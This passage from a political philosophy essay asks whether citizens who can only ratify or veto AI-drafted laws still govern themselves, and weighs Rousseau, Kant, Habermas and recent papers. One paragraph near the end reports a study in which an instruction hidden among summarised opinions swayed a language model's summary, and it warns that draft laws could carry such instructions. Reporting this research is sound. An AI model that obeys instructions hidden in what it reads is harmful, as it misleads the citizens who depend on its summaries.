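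| Kant's true republic | Doubtful | No | Voters give their own assent, but Kant wants them to legislate through deputies, and they have none |
| Habermas | No | No | Citizens have no assured way to raise a problem, change a draft or reopen a law |
| Lovett and Zuehl | Thinly | Hardly ever | Supporters can jointly adopt a text but shape little of it. People who let a draft pass usually share no plan to adopt it |
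| Reiter | Barely | No | Citizens take little part in making the law. Under a blocking veto, a drafter that bears none of the consequences can also bind them |
| Lafont | In part | Rarely | Voters who judge a text do not defer blindly on it, but they do not control what comes next. Most people will not have examined a law that passed in silence |
| Pettit | No | No | Citizens can stop changes but cannot make the system act, so it keeps its discretion to leave things as they are |

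Ratification does better on most accounts because a proposal never becomes law through silence. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) compares five theories of the social contract and argues that Rousseau rejected tacit consent because failing to object is not a way of taking part. This is right about new laws, but Rousseau did let silence keep an old law in force. The paper also argues that co-authorship becomes "illusory" when citizens neither know how an automated system sets the rules nor have a say in them. Ratification only partly solves this problem, because voters would see the text but perhaps not the alternatives that the system had rejected.

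In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) welcome AI summaries of what a population wants as a way for people to understand one another, but they oppose making them binding. When people vote, everyone can see that each ballot counts once, whereas nobody can easily check that a language model gave each person's statement equal weight. This objection applies most directly to the blocking veto, where the system's text binds people by default. Under ratification, a visible count of votes still decides the outcome, but the system chooses the question people vote on.

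Pettit's verdict raises the question of whether a machine can dominate anyone. Lazar (2024) suggests in *Automatic Authorities* that a computing system very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could act otherwise and is not under another agent's effective control. If a company or ministry controls the system, the power belongs to that body. Either way, somebody or something has power over the citizens even if they must ratify its laws, because the system can still leave a problem unaddressed.

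### Citizens write almost no laws today

Defenders of the veto can reply that these verdicts set a standard no large democracy meets. Officials propose most laws, lawyers and lobbyists write them, and most citizens never vote on any of them. Citizens who ratified every law would have more control over each one than voters have almost anywhere now.

A law may not need to have been written by a human. The New Digest's *Congress.AI* describes a congressional aide who asks a chatbot for legislation on some minor topic and pastes the resulting dozen pages into a large bill. Both houses pass the bill and the president signs it, but nobody has read those pages. The post expresses doubt that they are really law, because the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas defined law as an "ordinance of reason for the common good" and no human reasoning went into the pages beyond the request. It objects less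 if Congress thinks the draft through before approving it. One reader replied that the request was itself a human judgement. Another replied that an executive who signs a bill gives it a unity of reason that the legislature's patchwork lacked.

If approval can supply the missing reasoning, citizens who study a draft before ratifying it can supply it too. Under the blocking veto, however, pages would routinely go unread, and not even an aide would have requested them. But Aquinas's definition cannot settle who authors a law, because it requires that whoever is responsible for the community reasoned about the law, and a thoughtful king could do that alone.

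The comparison with today's democracies also leaves out the ways citizens can influence laws besides voting on them. Someone who wants to exempt private wells can press their representative, support a rival or stand for office. This affects what the laws contain, just as competition to run the water department would have lowered the charge. Citizens who could only veto laws would lose this control over their lawmakers, although they would gain control over whether each law passes. That might still be an improvement for citizens whose parties ignored them between elections.

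### The lawgiver who stays

Rousseau himself had an outsider draft a people's first laws, and Kim (2024), in *Political AI and the General Will of Rousseau*, uses this to argue for AI legislators. Kim argues that majority rule leaves out minorities and that politicians serve their parties. Finding the general will requires an impartial view of everyone's interests, so Rousseau wanted a lawgiver with no private stake in the result. An AI system could collect the opinions of far more people than any politician could, and look for policies that everyone could accept. Kim concludes that AI legislators could put Rousseau's democracy into practice.

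Kim also warns that the data may be biased, that a government or a few companies may monopolise them, and that most people cannot check how a system reached its conclusions. Kim therefore wants systems that can explain their reasoning and an organisation to supervise how people manage the data.

Even a system that met these conditions would differ from Rousseau's lawgiver, who leaves after the founding and never has the right to enact anything. An AI system would resemble him fairly closely if it drafted a constitution for citizens to discuss and ratify, and they then switched it off. One that drafted every law for decades would be more like the Roman decemvirs if they had stayed in office.

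Data about what people want may also be the wrong basis for finding the general will. A system that analyzed every household's habits during a drought would find that most like to water their lawns. Rousseau called the sum of such private preferences the will of all. People may work out what they want as members of the town only when they have to decide on a rule for everyone. *Beyond Personhood* makes a similar point.

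According to *Beyond Personhood* (2024), individuals in Rousseau's theory not only generate data for the general will but also help to create it, and its decisions become legitimate when they recommit themselves to it. Ratification at least gives citizens an occasion to recommit, whereas a blocking veto lets a law pass without their doing so. Kim's own account of freedom also favors ratification, since Kim writes that others cannot grant people freedom and that people must actively pursue it.

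### Choosing the veto-only role by vote

A people might also choose this arrangement freely. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was above 75 per cent in China, 40 per cent in the United States and 31 per cent in Britain. If most citizens voted for the veto-only role and could vote to end it, it would seem odd to complain that they did not govern themselves.

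Rousseau would object that a people cannot give away its power to make laws, even by a unanimous vote, because it cannot commit its future will. Defenders of the veto can fairly answer that citizens who may refuse every new law have made no such commitment. But these citizens have given up the power to repeal, so laws they ratified years ago would bind them even if they no longer wanted them. Kant's argument against a permanent creed applies here too.

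The arrangement is easier to defend if citizens can revoke it, but then somebody must be able to propose revoking it. In the veto-only role, only the AI systems can propose anything, so citizens would have to wait for the systems to suggest their own removal. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to shape even the rules that govern them, and here only they could propose those rules. If citizens can start the vote themselves, they hold an initiative on at least one subject and are no longer in the veto-only role. Scheduled votes would also work. Every four years, for example, citizens could vote, as in Rousseau's regular assemblies, on whether to keep the arrangement and whether to leave the drafting to the same system. Citizens would then author the arrangement but, as with Lovett and Zuehl's elders, not necessarily the laws it produced.

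Citizens might also be unable to use their right to revoke. Chung and Schiff point out that Locke's revocable consent assumes a realistic way out, which people lack when they depend on services that AI runs. After twenty years, a country might have thousands of connected laws that only the system fully understood, and few people with practice in writing new ones. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, warns of "political deskilling", in which citizens who trust an AI system to act on their preferences stop trying to understand what they are voting for. Revel and Pénigaud add that people who believed a system was superintelligent might think nobody was qualified to resist its judgement. These are predictions rather than findings, but they are a reason to hold the ballot often and keep some human drafters in practice.

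### A system that shares the citizens' aims

Suppose instead that the system's goals match the citizens' exactly. It would then propose the laws they would have chosen, so they would not need the power to propose others. Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, which Revel and Pénigaud discuss, takes this idea to an extreme. A computer called Multivac has so much data on the population that it needs to interview only one voter a year to select the country's leaders.

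AI systems can already predict people's political choices to some extent. Gudiño-Rosero used data from volunteers in Brazil who chose between pairs of policies from the 2022 presidential candidates' programmes. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted others correctly about 70 to 77 per cent of the time, which was better than assuming that people always side with their preferred candidate. The predictions were more accurate for younger, liberal and college-educated people. These were fairly old models, and newer ones may do much better, so a reply to the argument from shared aims should not depend on prediction errors.

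One difficulty is that there may be no single answer to what a people would have chosen. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters, which could apply to a town choosing between a sprinkler ban, a higher water price and rationing.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ban | Price | Rationing |
| 2 | Price | Rationing | Ban |
| 1 | Rationing | Price | Ban |

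If each of the seven voters names one favourite, the ban wins with four votes. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, the higher price wins with nine points to the ban's eight. A system that knew all seven rankings would still have to choose how to count them, and that choice would decide the law. People's preferences can also depend on how they are asked, for example in public or by secret ballot.

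*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* makes the related objection that any goal a system pursues favours some values over others.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) adds that even a technically correct decision lacks legitimacy if people had no recognised way to challenge it. When 600 residents want a ban and 400 do not, a system cannot share the aims of all 1,000, so it has to settle a disagreement they might have preferred to keep arguing about.

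The system may also have helped form the aims it shares with citizens. Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau’s “General Will” and AI*, argues that AI controlled by a few large companies erodes the general will by privatising public debate, individualising people's practices, weakening personal and collective will, and risking technological despotism. If citizens learned about the wells mainly from the system that drafted the water rule, their agreement with the draft would be weak evidence that the system had followed their will.

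Getting the law one would have chosen is different from choosing it. Suppose a man knows his sister so well that he can pick the flat she would have picked. If he signs the lease for her, she gets the right flat, but he decided where she lives. If he shows her the flat and she signs, she has made a decision, though she has seen only one flat and has to trust him about the others. A people that ratified the laws of a perfectly aligned AI system would be in the same position as the sister when she signs. A people with only a blocking veto would be in the position she would be in if the lease took effect unless she objected in time.

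Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI ruler that follows its own excellent judgement about justice. People who value democracy only for its results would have to prefer the algocrat if it governed better. As with Lovett and Zuehl's law-making algorithm, those who value democracy because it makes citizens equals may have no objection either. The remaining objection is that the algocrat's policies "would not issue from our own agency", so people would feel alienated from the world those policies created. Lechterman leaves open how much weight this objection has, and thinks many people might give up their part in law-making to end serious injustice. That could be reasonable, but they would be giving up self-legislation in return for better laws rather than finding a new form of it.

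### A thousand proposals a year

Human drafters are slow, which limits how many texts voters have to judge. AI systems would remove this limit. Suppose they make 1,000 proposals a year and a citizen needs an hour to read each one, hear the arguments and decide. Each citizen would then spend 1,000 hours a year on proposals, which is half the hours of a full-time job (40 hours a week for 50 weeks). The Swiss, who vote unusually often, decided only about 700 national questions between 1848 and early 2024.

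More realistically, a citizen might spend 20 hours a year on the proposals. In a town of 10,000 voters, that is 200,000 hours a year, and their effect depends heavily on the kind of veto the voters hold.

Suppose that under ratification a law needs the support of 40 per cent of all voters, and that nobody votes on a draft without studying it. Each law then takes at least 4,000 hours of attention, so the town can pass at most 50 a year. The other 950 proposals fail, including any urgent ones. Voters would keep control of what became law, but the 1,000 drafts might be bundled into 50 packages in response, which tends to give an agenda-setter more power.

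Under a blocking veto, each draft would get 200 readers if people spread their reading evenly. The Massachusetts rule for by-laws would require 300 signatures within about a week to force a vote in this town. Even if all 200 readers of a draft objected to it, they would need 100 more signatures from people who had not read it. Most of the 1,000 drafts would probably become law, and hardly anyone could say whether silence meant approval.

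In a country of 10 million voters, a new random panel of 500 could instead study each draft and advise everyone else. With 1,000 drafts a year, the panels would need 500,000 members, so a voter would have about a 5 per cent chance of serving in any given year. But unless the other voters had good reason to expect the panel to decide as they would, following this better-informed group would be the kind of shortcut Lafont criticises.

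Citizens could also let AI assistants read draft laws for them. The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed giving each citizen a personal bot, trained on their preferences, that would negotiate laws with other citizens' bots. Lechterman objects that this neglects public debate, in which people test their preferences and sometimes change them. Assistants can also be manipulated. Gudiño-Rosero tested hiding an instruction among the opinions that a language model was summarising for a group. This changed the summary's overall position in about 58 per cent of cases without any defence, and in 20 per cent with the best defence. The main tests used a small model, and stronger ones may resist better, but a draft law could carry hidden instructions too. If assistants both read the drafts and cast the votes, citizens would still formally hold the veto, but AI systems would mostly be the ones using it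 to check other AI systems.

Rousseau believed a healthy state needs few laws, so he would have thought that a people with 1,000 new ones a year was already in trouble. One could call most of the proposals decrees and leave them to the government. The AI system would then be part of the government, and Rousseau requires that the people be able to dismiss the government.

### Adding powers one at a time

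Gudiño-Rosero concludes that human involvement in AI systems that represent citizens "should extend beyond a final approval step", and that citizens and institutions should also control how people build these systems and use their results. Suppose citizens start with only the power to ratify laws and gain one power at a time, so we can see how far beyond approval they would need to go.

With an *initiative*, residents who want to exempt private wells can write that version and put it to a vote. This satisfies Scott's reading of Rousseau for the laws that citizens write. It also lets citizens force a neglected problem onto the agenda, which is part of what Habermas requires, and in Pettit's terms it gives them a remedy when the system fails to act. In principle, an unrestricted initiative includes most of the other powers, because citizens could use it to propose a repeal or a new drafter.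 But organising a petition is a slow and expensive way to correct one clause, so the system could ignore any complaint too small to justify the effort.

*Amendment* deals with single clauses. If voters can add the exemption before the final vote, its supporters become authors of that clause in Lovett and Zuehl's sense, and the public's reasons can change a draft, as Habermas wants. Millions of people cannot easily edit a text together, so they might leave this to a citizens' assembly, chosen by lot to discuss an issue and make recommendations. Revel and Pénigaud observe that members of such assemblies come to see themselves as a group and claim authorship of their proposals, which does not happen when an AI system merges statements from people who never meet. But they note that assemblies mostly answer the questions their organisers set, and an assembly that could only amend the system's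 drafts would have the same weakness.

*Instructions to the drafter* let citizens decide what a law is for before the system writes it. This largely satisfies Lafont, because citizens control the aims and leave the details to a drafter whose work they can check. It also strengthens joint authorship, since the citizens' intention precedes the draft. Ricaud and Galushko say that even if AI agents debate the law, somebody must decide what they should debate and which aspects matter. They suggest that the agents' output can include a list of articles for humans to decide. For a water rule, humans might need to decide whether farms come under the ban and whether richer households pay larger fines. Instructions would also reduce the work. If 1,000 drafts followed from 20 instructions, citizens could spend most of their time debating those instructions.

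*Expiry dates* would make each law lapse after, say, five years unless citizens renewed it. They would answer Kant's worry about binding later generations, but would not satisfy any of the other accounts by themselves. The system would still write the replacement, and citizens who could not do without a law would accept a worse version rather than let it lapse. Citizens would also have more to read. If they passed all 1,000 proposals in the first year, they would face 1,000 renewals in the sixth, on top of that year's new proposals. If laws renewed automatically unless somebody objected, the dates would change very little.

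A power of *repeal* is more useful, because citizens can use it on just the laws they dislike. It also lets their silence about an old law count as consent in Rousseau's sense. Together with the initiative, amendment and lively public debate, repeal comes close to meeting Habermas's standard, if citizens can also reopen the rules of law-making.

Finally, citizens could be given the power to *replace the system*, either with another AI system or with people. This supplies the regular dismissal vote that was missing from Putterman's reading of Rousseau. It also gives citizens the control Pettit wants over who drafts the laws, though he would still want courts or similar bodies where individuals could contest a law. Kant's true republic requires deputies, so citizens would have to elect people to make the laws, perhaps with the system drafting for them. Reiter could accept the arrangement without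 deputies, since citizens would take part in most stages and the system would have no authority to bind them.

This last power works only if there is another drafter to choose. If one company supplied every system, a vote to replace the drafter might bring back the same model under another name. Chung and Schiff propose that every AI system in government should have a named authority that is legally responsible for it. Citizens would then at least know whom to dismiss. Citizens would also need the existing laws and the data behind them in a form that a new drafter could use. Otherwise, residents who voted out the system over its water rule might have to keep the rule until somebody worked out how to rewrite it.
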